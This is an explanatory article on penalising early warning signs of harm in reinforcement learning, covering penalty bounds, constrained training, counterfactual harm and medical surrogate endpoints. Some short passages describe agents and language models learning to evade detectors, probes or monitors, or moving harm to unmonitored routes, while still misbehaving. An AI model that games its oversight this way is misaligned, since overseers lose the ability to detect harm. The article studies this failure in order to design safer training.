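# Penalising Precursors of Harm in Reinforcement Learning

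## Rewards, penalties and early warning signs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and train large language models. To train the agent to avoid a harm, such as a crash or a destroyed file, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever that harm occurs.

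The designer can also subtract the penalty earlier, when something happens that tends to come before the harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian too fast or a monitoring program raising an alarm. Such a warning sign is called a precursor. Penalising it could allow training with fewer real accidents, but the agent may learn to suppress the sign without reducing the harm.

### A car and a pedestrian

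*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses the example of an agent that controls a car's speed while somebody stands in the road ahead. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. The *action* is to press the accelerator, the brake or neither. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the car enters a new state.

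Some invented numbers make this concrete. The car travels at 20 mph, about 9 metres a second, and the pedestrian is 27 metres ahead, or three seconds away. The agent earns 1 for each second at full speed, 0 for each second of braking or waiting, and −100 for hitting the pedestrian, which ends the trip. Later rewards count for less: each second of delay multiplies them by a *discount factor*, written γ, here 0.9. The *return* is the discounted sum of everything the agent goes on to receive:

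$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Keeping speed gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, then a discounted crash penalty of 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9, for a return of about −70.2. Braking for two seconds while the pedestrian crosses and then driving on indefinitely gives a return of 8.1.

The *Q function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The *value* of a state is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take there. For an agent that sticks with its first choice, Q is −70.2 for keeping speed and 8.1 for braking. An agent with accurate Q figures need only pick the action with the highest Q. But it has to estimate those figures from experience, and nobody wants it to experience the −100.

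### Why the harm itself is a poor signal

Serious harm is rare. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. A companion brief, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), counts 6,529 pedestrians among the year's 36,640 dead. Americans drove roughly 3.3 trillion miles that year, so an agent that drove like the average American and learned only from pedestrian deaths would have one death to learn from every 509 million miles, on average.

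*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses how the rarity of safety-critical events affects training. Each training step uses a batch of samples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The paper assumes that only one sample in 10^r involves a safety-critical event, that the other samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on which kind it is. Under these assumptions, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10^r times that of an estimate that counts only the critical samples, or a million times if one sample in a million is critical. Liu and Feng made the assumptions to simplify the theorem and do not think the problem depends on them holding exactly. The problem also gets worse as the system becomes safer, because the remaining events become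 rarer.

The penalty also arrives late. The −100 comes on impact, seconds after the choice that mattered, so the learning algorithm has to trace the blame back through every step in between. A designer can't easily mark the decisive step by hand either, because, as Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, it is hard to foresee where along a path the crucial action lies.

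Collecting the data is also a problem because, as Thomas and colleagues note, agents without a predictive model of their surroundings must commit some violations before they can learn to avoid them. They may also forget what they learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied deep Q-networks, agents that estimate Q with a neural network, and found that on toy problems they kept returning to catastrophes for as long as training went on. Such a network typically learns from a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids crashes, new crash records stop arriving and the old ones drop out of the store. Nothing then keeps the estimated value of crashing low, and the policy drifts back towards it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a driverless car that must occasionally run somebody over to remember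 not to. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't prevent this, because the penalty leaves the store along with the crash record.

A simulator resets after each attempt, but an agent that learns from its mistakes in the real world can cause permanent harm, for example by hitting a person with a car or deleting the only copy of a file.

### Five kinds of precursor

A precursor is an event or state that tends to come before a harm and that a person or system can notice early enough to make a difference. The word covers several rather different things.

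| Precursor | On the car example | Who or what notices it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger state | 27 metres away and not slowing | A hand-written distance rule, or a learned predictor | Seconds before impact, by a margin the designer picks |
| Irrecoverable state | 5 metres away at full speed | A model of the car's motion that tries out the possible actions | Under a second |
| Near miss | The car brakes at its limit and stops just short | Motion sensors, then people reviewing video | After the moment has passed; early only with respect to some later crash |
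| Rule breach | 30 mph in a 20 mph zone | A speed reading set against the limit | Possibly minutes, before any pedestrian is in sight |
| Detector alarm | A program flags a likely collision | The program | As early as its designers can make it reliable |

**Danger states.** Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one that is fewer than a set number of steps from a catastrophe. The idea works because the physical world changes gradually, so an agent does not jump straight from safety to catastrophe. After each crash, their agent stores the last few states before it as "danger" and the earlier ones as "safe", and a second network, the danger model, learns to tell them apart. The method therefore needs some crashes to learn from. It also assumes that a good policy seldom enters danger states. That is plausible on an empty motorway but much less so in a town, where a competent driver regularly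 passes within three seconds of people on the pavement. Penalising distance alone would therefore punish ordinary driving.

**Irrecoverable states.** Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. For example, Rule 126 of the UK Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 12 metres at 20 mph, with 6 metres for reacting and 6 for braking. A driver who first notices a pedestrian 10 metres away will hit them unless the car swerves, whereas a computer that brakes at once can still stop from about 6 metres. The point of no return therefore depends on the car and its driver, and a camera image alone can't show it. In Thomas and colleagues' approach, the engineer lists only the violations, and a learned model of the dynamics is used to look ahead and identify the irrecoverable states. The look-ahead can be short because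 it only has to cover the time the car takes to stop.

A warning that comes only in irrecoverable states is too late for this pedestrian. In principle, a penalty in those states could still lower the value of the states that lead to them, and so change what the agent does on the next trip. But when Lipton and colleagues set the warning margin so small that the danger model responded only once a catastrophe was inevitable, the penalty did not seem to help.

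Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, define a near-crash as any circumstance in which a driver, pedestrian, cyclist or animal has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Rapid means steering, braking or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits. Near-crashes are appealing as a training signal because they happen roughly 10 to 15 times as often as crashes. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) explains that they are hard to grade because there is no impact to measure. Since the definition includes the evasive manoeuvre, penalising near-crashes also penalises the hard braking that saves a pedestrian.

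**Rule breaches** can be detected with just a rule and a measurement, without any prediction, and they can show up long before anyone is in danger. However, they are less closely tied to the harm. NHTSA estimates that about 27 per cent of US traffic deaths in 2025 were speeding-related (10,035 of 36,640), so checking for speeding would have given no warning of the rest.

**Detector alarms.** An alarm is a program's output and can be wrong, whereas the other precursors are facts about the road or the car, even when finding them takes a model. In Liu and Feng's example, a car predicts a jaywalker's path slightly wrongly, which leads to either a false alarm and needless caution or a missed alarm and an accident. Designers can lower a detector's miss rate (the share of bad cases it fails to flag) by accepting a higher false-alarm rate (the share of good cases it flags wrongly), or the reverse.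 *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*, for instance, describes a warning of less than a second with a controlled false-alarm rate. For language models, the detector may be a judge, which evaluates the model's text, or a probe, which measures its internal activity. Training against either can produce a model that misbehaves as before but no longer sets off the alarm.

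### Training a language model on groups of answers

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and *MDP-GRPO* (2026) still takes it as the baseline to improve on. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath's own runs, and a scoring model or a checking program gives each answer a reward. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

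$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO, an older method, trains a second network of similar size to estimate values. GRPO uses the group average instead. One further term limits how far a single update can move the model, and another keeps the model close to a reference copy.

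Suppose four answers all solve the task and earn a reward of 1, but a detector flags one of them for cheating and its reward is reduced. The flagged answer then has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58, whatever the size of the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If the detector flags all four, their rewards are equal again, and *RePO* (2025) notes that equal rewards make every advantage zero. The penalty can therefore push the model away from cheating only while some answers in the group go unflagged.

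The basic method also gives the whole answer one score, so a penalty for one bad step lowers the probability of the good steps around it. DeepSeekMath describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, which would let a trainer apply the penalty closer to where the warning sign appeared.

### Four responses

The most direct response to a detectable precursor, though not the only one, is to subtract an amount from the reward each time it occurs. Lambert and colleagues describe such penalties as a current practice for harmful states and actions. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards or penalties to guide learning. The size of the penalty matters because an agent will accept it if the gain from the task is large enough.

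A cap instead limits how often the agent may enter a danger state, say once per hundred trips, and the agent maximises its reward within that limit. The common technique, Lagrangian relaxation, amounts to a penalty that grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

Blocking overrides the action and can leave the reward unchanged. One method that Thomas and colleagues compared with their own filters out actions that a learned safety estimate rates as too risky, and also uses a cap. Another switches control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts a violation. Blocking requires a precursor that can be detected before the action takes effect, so it can't use near misses that reviewers find on video afterwards. It may also protect only while the override is running, because the underlying policy may never have learned to brake.

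The last option is to drop the example from training. DeepSeekMath describes a version of this for wrong answers, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own outputs that pass a correctness check. Suppose that in a group of four answers, one solves the task honestly, one solves it by cheating, and two fail. With no intervention, the cheating answer has an advantage of +1. A penalty that cancels its reward changes the advantage to −0.58, and the model becomes less likely to write that answer. If the trainer drops the answer instead, the update doesn't directly make it more or less likely.

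### What the evidence has to answer

Researchers studying such penalties ask whether the penalty makes the precursor rarer, and whether the harm becomes rarer along with it. They can usually answer the first question from the training log. Answering the second requires counting harms, which are scarce, and this is why penalising a precursor was attractive in the first place.

Penalising a warning sign can make it less frequent without reducing the harm it warns of. Suppose a penalty on hard braking cuts a car's near misses by half. The car may have learned to slow down earlier, or it may have learned to brake gently for pedestrians and so hit a few more of them. The near-miss count could be the same in both cases, so the designer would need to count collisions to tell which had happened.

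## How large a penalty must be and when it should fire

After choosing a precursor to penalise, a designer has to decide how much reward to subtract and when. Some penalties have no lasting effect on behaviour, whatever their size, because the agent later regains the subtracted reward.

### Penalties that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in score each time it moves from s to a next state s′:

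$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each state's potential enters the total twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the discount factor makes the two amounts equal. After T steps, only the ends of the sum remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long run, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If episodes end, the designer has to give the final states a potential of zero, or what remains of the first term will favour some endings over others.

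Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates what happens without the cancellation. A simulated bicycle loses 1 per move and receives 100 at the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. The bicycle then gains 2 for each move forward and loses 1 for each move back, so it can collect more by circling for ever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With potentials, each move back subtracts the 3 that the move forward added.

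The same cancellation makes a penalty on danger ineffective. Suppose danger states have a potential of −10, all other states have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent receives −9 on entering a danger state, 1 for each further step it stays there, and 10 on leaving. If it enters, stays one more step and leaves, the discounted total is −9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 0. A crash also ends the visit, so the agent receives the same 10 when it crashes.

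Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an agent more cautious than its task reward implies. If the best policy under the task reward runs a 1 per cent risk of crashing, the best policy after shaping runs it too. Shaping can only change how the agent learns that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q values include the potential. A low potential on danger states thus works like a low first estimate of their value, which experience can overturn. The low estimate might spare the agent some crashes early in training.

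Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A penalty meant to add caution has to change the best policy, so it cannot be potential-based. The agent must not recover the penalty for entering a danger state when it leaves, which means the size of the penalty matters.

### Rare accidents need enormous penalties

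In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car that is learning to overtake and whose designer penalises only accidents. A trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly, and an accident earns −r. If reckless driving causes an accident with probability p, accidents lower its expected reward by about pr. Recklessness can gain at most 2 per trip, so a penalty well above 2/p is enough to deter it, but a penalty far below 1/p may leave it with a higher expected reward than careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want p to be around one in a billion, so the penalty must be far above a billion.

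Such a penalty makes training very noisy, because the variance of the reward grows roughly as pr². Engineers usually reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, but here the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

A precursor that occurs more often can carry the same expected cost with a much smaller penalty:

| | Accident | Precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per trip | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
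| Penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost per trip | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Trips needed to estimate the cost with a standard error of 0.1 | about 100 million | about 100,000 |

The saving depends on the accident rate staying at one per thousand precursors, whatever the agent learns to do. An agent might halve the number of precursors while making each remaining one four times as likely to lead to an accident. Its precursor cost would then fall from 1 to 0.5, while its accident cost would rise from 1 to 2.

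### How large is large enough

Thomas and colleagues derived a penalty that is guaranteed to work under certain assumptions. The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. Task rewards lie between known limits, r_min and r_max. Once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H\* steps. After the violation the agent stays where it is and pays C at every later step. The best policy then never takes an unsafe action, provided that

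$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H\* steps and then −C forever. At worst, a safe action earns r_min forever, because the agent can always stay safe from a safe state. The bound is the value of C at which the two returns are equal.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.106 if H\* is 10, 1.73 if it is 100 and 151 if it is 500. The required penalty grows with H\* because it lies H\* steps in the future, and discounting multiplies its value by γ^H\*.

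The first two figures look small because the agent receives the penalty C again at every step after the violation. The discounted totals, C/(1 − γ), are 100 times as large, at 10.6 and 173, and the most an agent can earn from the task is 100. A single penalty of 0.106 on impact would therefore be 100 times too small. In the pedestrian example, where γ is 0.9 and the crash comes three steps after the wrong choice, the bound requires a single penalty of about 3.72, so the example's penalty of 100 was far more than enough. Even 3.72 is higher than necessary, because the bound assumes that the safe choice earns the minimum reward forever, whereas waiting for the pedestrian and then driving on earns 8.1.

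Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to an agent with a learned model of the dynamics. The model has to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent has to plan for the worst of them. Their working algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state, simulates ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and penalises simulated violations as well as real ones. It averages over the networks' predictions because planning for the worst seemed to hold back exploration. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the algorithm, and the evidence for it is experimental.

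The experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a runner called the half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Falling over counted as a violation, or for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Averaged over five runs, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as four safety methods that had no model of the dynamics, with a fraction of their violations. Because those methods had no model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The same algorithm with the penalty C set to zero learned at a competitive speed but committed more violations. Raising C by hand cut violations substantially but slowed learning of the task. The violations counted in these experiments were the simulated harm itself, not just warning signs of it.

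Choosing a penalty is harder when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if it has at least probability p of eventually leading to a violation, even with the best later choices. They assume that after such an action, a violation comes within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, their condition on the penalty C has a solution only if qγ^H is greater than p. But q can't exceed p, as they note, so no penalty satisfies the condition. Fixing the algebra wouldn't remove the difficulty, because actions just below and just above the risk threshold are almost equally dangerous, and a larger penalty lowers the value of both by almost the same amount.

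Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this gap into their formula. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards, and call it the Minmax penalty:

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

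This negative number replaces the task reward in the unsafe state. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to finish, across all starting states and all policies that do finish. K, the controllability, is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. Zero is excluded because two routes can be equally safe. When outcomes depend mostly on chance, K is small and the penalty has to be large.

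In their simplest example, each step gives a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. With no extra penalty, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state because that ends the negative rewards soonest. Without randomness, D is 2 and K is 1, and any reward below −2 in the unsafe state makes the goal the better choice. The Minmax penalty grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the bound of Thomas and colleagues grows exponentially with the delay before the violation.

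The penalty given by Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula is sufficient but not always necessary. An agent one step from a hazard and one step from a high-reward goal, for example, will choose the goal without any penalty. Their claim that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe for all task rewards is therefore too strong.

D and K are hard to calculate in practice, so their algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated, which amounts to assuming that K is 1. On a small grid with a lava square, large hand-set penalties slowed learning and small ones produced unsafe policies, while the learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety reasonably well. The learned penalty also grew as the researchers made the agent slip more often. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision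 ended the run. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often than an unmodified learner and two learners trained with a cap of zero on collisions. It also collected less reward, partly because it took longer routes.

Both formulas apply to states from which the agent doesn't return. However, the agent usually continues after a near miss or a danger state, so it incurs the penalty on every visit. The right size for that penalty depends on how early the warning comes.

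### Firing too early or too late

Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100, and a car that passes within three seconds of a pedestrian crashes one time in a million. The expected crash penalty is then 0.0001 per pass, so a penalty of 1 per pass overstates the danger ten-thousandfold. If a trip through town involves a hundred such passes and its reward is less than 100, the best policy is to stay parked.

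Keeping an agent well away from danger during training has another drawback. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, point out that engineers often start training runs only from states well inside the safe region. The agent then rarely visits the edge of that region and may behave unsafely if it ends up there.

A penalty on irrecoverable states can only work by lowering the value of earlier choices. It does this best if it fires as soon as the agent enters the irrecoverable region. The delay H\* is then zero, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, any positive penalty C satisfies the bound of Thomas and colleagues. But detecting that entry requires a model that looks ahead.

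Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, gives a small example of why looking ahead is necessary. In a simulated world, an agent has two steps to bring somebody water, and the water is poisoned. Handing it over does harm. Working on another task does no immediate harm, but it leaves only one step, in which the agent can either hand over the poisoned water or miss the deadline. The agent can avoid harm only by replacing the water at once. A filter that judged every immediate consequence correctly still allowed the delay.

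A graded penalty avoids the need to pick one moment for the penalty to fire. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, keep the large penalty C for the violation and also train a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Positive task rewards shrink as this estimate rises. With the scaling factor at 1 and an estimate of 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 0.7. Across seven simulated robot tasks, they report considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with competitive or higher returns. The intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues similarly subtracts an amount proportional to the predicted danger.

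A critic of this kind estimates what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. Early in training, it may therefore give a high risk estimate for a state that a skilled driver could handle easily, because the agent still drives poorly.

### Charging only for harm the agent caused

Vaskov and colleagues handle the timing problem by comparing the agent with a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible. At each state the agent visits, their method reruns the next few steps under the default policy, using the same random conditions the agent faced, such as the grip of the road. It then subtracts the default policy's violation from the agent's and penalises any positive difference. For example, a car travelling at full speed five metres from a pedestrian will hit them even under full braking, so the agent receives no penalty if it brakes and is penalised only for the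 extra severity if it accelerates.

This adapts a definition from Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which applied it to drug doses and found that the standard method of choosing a dose from average treatment effects was needlessly harmful. The comparison has to be made case by case, because an agent that only had to match the default policy on average could offset new crashes in some conditions with crashes avoided in others.

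Vaskov and colleagues compared ten ways of writing the constraint. One test used a simulated rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and half of the runs started in states where the default policy fails. The best counterfactual version did worse than the default in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the best version without a counterfactual and 6 and 9 per cent for two established methods. In a harder test, parking a tractor with a trailer, the corresponding figures were 11, 16, 18 and 20 per cent. However, the best counterfactual version was different in each test, and the one that did best with the rover did worse than the default in 17 per cent of trailer runs, so the advantage depends on the version and the task. The extra simulation added 5 per cent to training time for the rover and 25 per cent for the trailer.

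The method also depends on a good default policy. In some of the trailer runs, the trained agent avoided a violation that the default, hard braking, did not avoid. If the agent had failed to avoid it too, it would have received no penalty, because the default would have done no better.

Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the same case with a different action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) therefore estimates from records, including data on HIV treatment, how cases would have gone under a different action. The penalty is β times the harm rate, which is the share of people who would have done better under a reference action. In an invented example with four patients and two stages, surgery at both stages gives a total outcome of 30 but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery at the first stage only gives a total of 29 and is worse in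 a quarter. On these figures, any β above 0.5 favours the more cautious plan.

The estimate needs strong assumptions. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the result, and the researcher must assume a value for the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. The researcher can't estimate this value from data, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

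### A fixed penalty or an adjustable one

The usual framework for a cap is the constrained Markov decision process, which sets a limit d on an expected cost J_c, such as the number of danger states per trip. Lagrangian relaxation subtracts w times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier w as training proceeds:

$$w \leftarrow \max\{0,\ w + \eta\,(J_c - d)\}$$

Here η sets how fast w changes. With a limit of 0.01 danger states per trip and an η of 50, w rises by 1 at each update if the agent enters 0.03 danger states per trip.

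If the process settles, the agent faces an ordinary penalty of w for each danger state, but nobody had to guess its size. If the designer later doubles every task reward, the multiplier also has to double, and the updates will move it there, whereas a penalty set by hand would stay the same and deter half as much.

However, *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) explains that raising the penalty weight over time guarantees that the constraint is met only once learning has converged. To limit expected damage during training, it proposes keeping the probability of a violation times the worst damage it could do below a set limit. A robot that might break the constraint on one run in ten could then train only if its worst violation did less than ten times the damage limit. *AlwaysSafe* raises the same problem with caps, since most agents trained this way are safe only after they have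 finished learning.

Caps also fail when the agent cannot meet them. If some violations are unavoidable and the limit is zero, J_c stays above d and the multiplier grows without bound. Vaskov and colleagues give this as a reason to count only the violations that the agent caused, and they use an adjustable multiplier after excluding the rest. Honari and colleagues object that a badly tuned safety threshold can leave the agent with a poor policy. In the collision tests of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, both learners with a cap of zero kept colliding often.

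A fixed penalty has a different weakness, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In Balogh's example, helping somebody has a reward of 3 and doing harm has a penalty of c, so the agent prefers the harmful option once its reward exceeds 3 + c. That threshold is 13 for a penalty of 10, and 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000. Multiplying the value of the harmful action by a fraction also only raises the threshold. In the same simulated world, the threshold for a single reward was 36 with a factor of one half and 3,391 with a factor of one hundredth.

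A finite penalty can be large enough for all rewards within a known range, but not for every possible reward. Balogh proves that if the value of every action lies between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough. Thomas and colleagues' bound also relies on a known maximum reward, which their algorithm takes from experience, so an unexpectedly large reward could make the current penalty C too small until the next update. An adjustable multiplier can also grow to offset a larger reward, but only after the agent has exceeded its limit.

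Balogh's own solution is to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses among the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do much the same for cars. The learned part of their system chooses a target speed, a position in the road and which vehicles to give way to. A separate planner, which is not learned, turns these choices into a path and rejects any path that leaves the road or passes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time. A high reward cannot override these rejections, but a wrong prediction can still let a dangerous path through. The researchers demonstrated the system in a simulator, on a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides, but did not compare it with other methods.

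## When an early warning sign can stand in for the harm

A large enough penalty will make a precursor rarer, but whether the harm also becomes rarer depends on why the two occur together and what the agent does instead. Medical statisticians have studied almost the same problem since the 1980s. A drug trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers would rather measure something that changes sooner.

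### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) describes surrogates as events that researchers believe to be precursors of that outcome. Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials showed that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

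Other surrogates have misled researchers. In prostate cancer trials, high doses of the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol shrank tumours and delayed the disease, but men on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raised the death rate. A surrogate can also fail to show a real benefit. Interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disorder from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers through which doctors thought it worked.

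In 1989 Prentice proposed a formal standard, which Weir and Taylor (2022) describe in *Informed decision‐making*. A surrogate is valid if a test for an effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice required that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that the treatment carry no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. With a penalty as the treatment, the second requirement becomes:

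$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{precursor, penalty}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{precursor})$$

The chance of harm must be the same whether or not the agent trained with the penalty, separately among episodes with the precursor and among those without it. Prentice also required that a change in the surrogate shift the average risk of the outcome.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The standard also doesn't remove the need to count harms. The version that *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies to multiple sclerosis requires, among other conditions, that the treatment significantly improve the clinical outcome itself, which researchers can check only by measuring that outcome.

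### How a precursor and a harm can be connected

| Causal pattern | Example | Effect of a penalty on the precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor → harm | Driving too fast makes a crash more likely | Harm falls |
| Precursor ← shared cause → harm | A poor camera makes a car wobble in its lane and also miss pedestrians | The car steers smoothly and still misses pedestrians |
| Precursor → harm ← second route | A car can hit somebody on a monitored shortcut or on an unmonitored back road | Harm falls on the shortcut and may rise on the back road |

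A log of past episodes would show a correlation in all three cases, and statistical adjustment doesn't reliably tell them apart. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's conditions leave out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that adjusting for a surrogate in the data isn't the same as controlling it in an experiment.

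Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that doctors act on the surrogate, which they consider arguably the most important complication. If a tumour survives the first round of drugs, the patient may get more aggressive treatment afterwards, and this can even out survival between a better and a worse first drug. A safety driver who takes over whenever an alarm sounds creates a similar problem. If training makes the alarm sound less often, the driver also takes over less often.

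### A penalty that moves the harm elsewhere

An invented example shows how large the error can be. In 1,000 episodes, an agent takes a shortcut 100 times and a harmless main road 900 times. A monitor flags every use of the shortcut. Each shortcut trip has a 1 per cent chance of harm, so the expected number of harms is 1. After the designer penalises the flag, the agent takes the shortcut only 20 times and makes the other 80 trips by a back road, which has no monitor and a 3 per cent chance of harm per trip. The number of flags falls by 80 per cent, but the expected number of harms rises to 2.6.

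With N precursors, a chance h of harm after each, and U expected harms that no precursor comes before, the total is

$$\text{expected harms} = N h + U = 20 \times 0.01 + 80 \times 0.03 = 2.6$$

Precursors have fallen by 80 per cent, but expected harms have risen by 160 per cent. The penalty would have reduced expected harms if the back road's risk had been below 1 per cent, or if the agent had moved at most 26 of the 80 trips to the back road and the rest to the main road.

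Before the penalty, the flag looked ideal because every harm followed a flag. With the penalty, the risk of harm in unflagged episodes rises from zero to about 0.24 per cent, so the flag fails Prentice's condition. The designer would easily see flags fall from 100 to 20 but might miss this failure, because even with 2.6 harms expected, there is about a 27 per cent chance of seeing no more than one.

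In the extreme case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, the treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by a second route, but *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can happen even under a criterion that requires the treatment to act only through the surrogate.

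Suppose there is no back road and the shortcut is the only source of harm. At first the agent takes it 90 times on dry days, with a 0.1 per cent risk of harm each time, and 10 times on wet days, with a 5 per cent risk, for 0.59 expected harms. Under the penalty, the agent shifts towards wet days, when the shortcut saves the most time, and takes it 20 times on dry days and 20 times on wet ones. Precursors fall by 60 per cent, but expected harms rise to 1.02, even though avoiding the shortcut is still safer on any given day.

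### Evidence from patients and evidence from trials

Buyse and colleagues separate two questions that a single correlation can blur: whether patients with a better surrogate result do better, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In operable breast cancer, patients with no detectable tumour left after initial drug treatment had less than half the rate of later relapse or death than other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this surrogate accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. In HER2-positive breast cancer, a treatment's effect on another surrogate, survival time without relapse, accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

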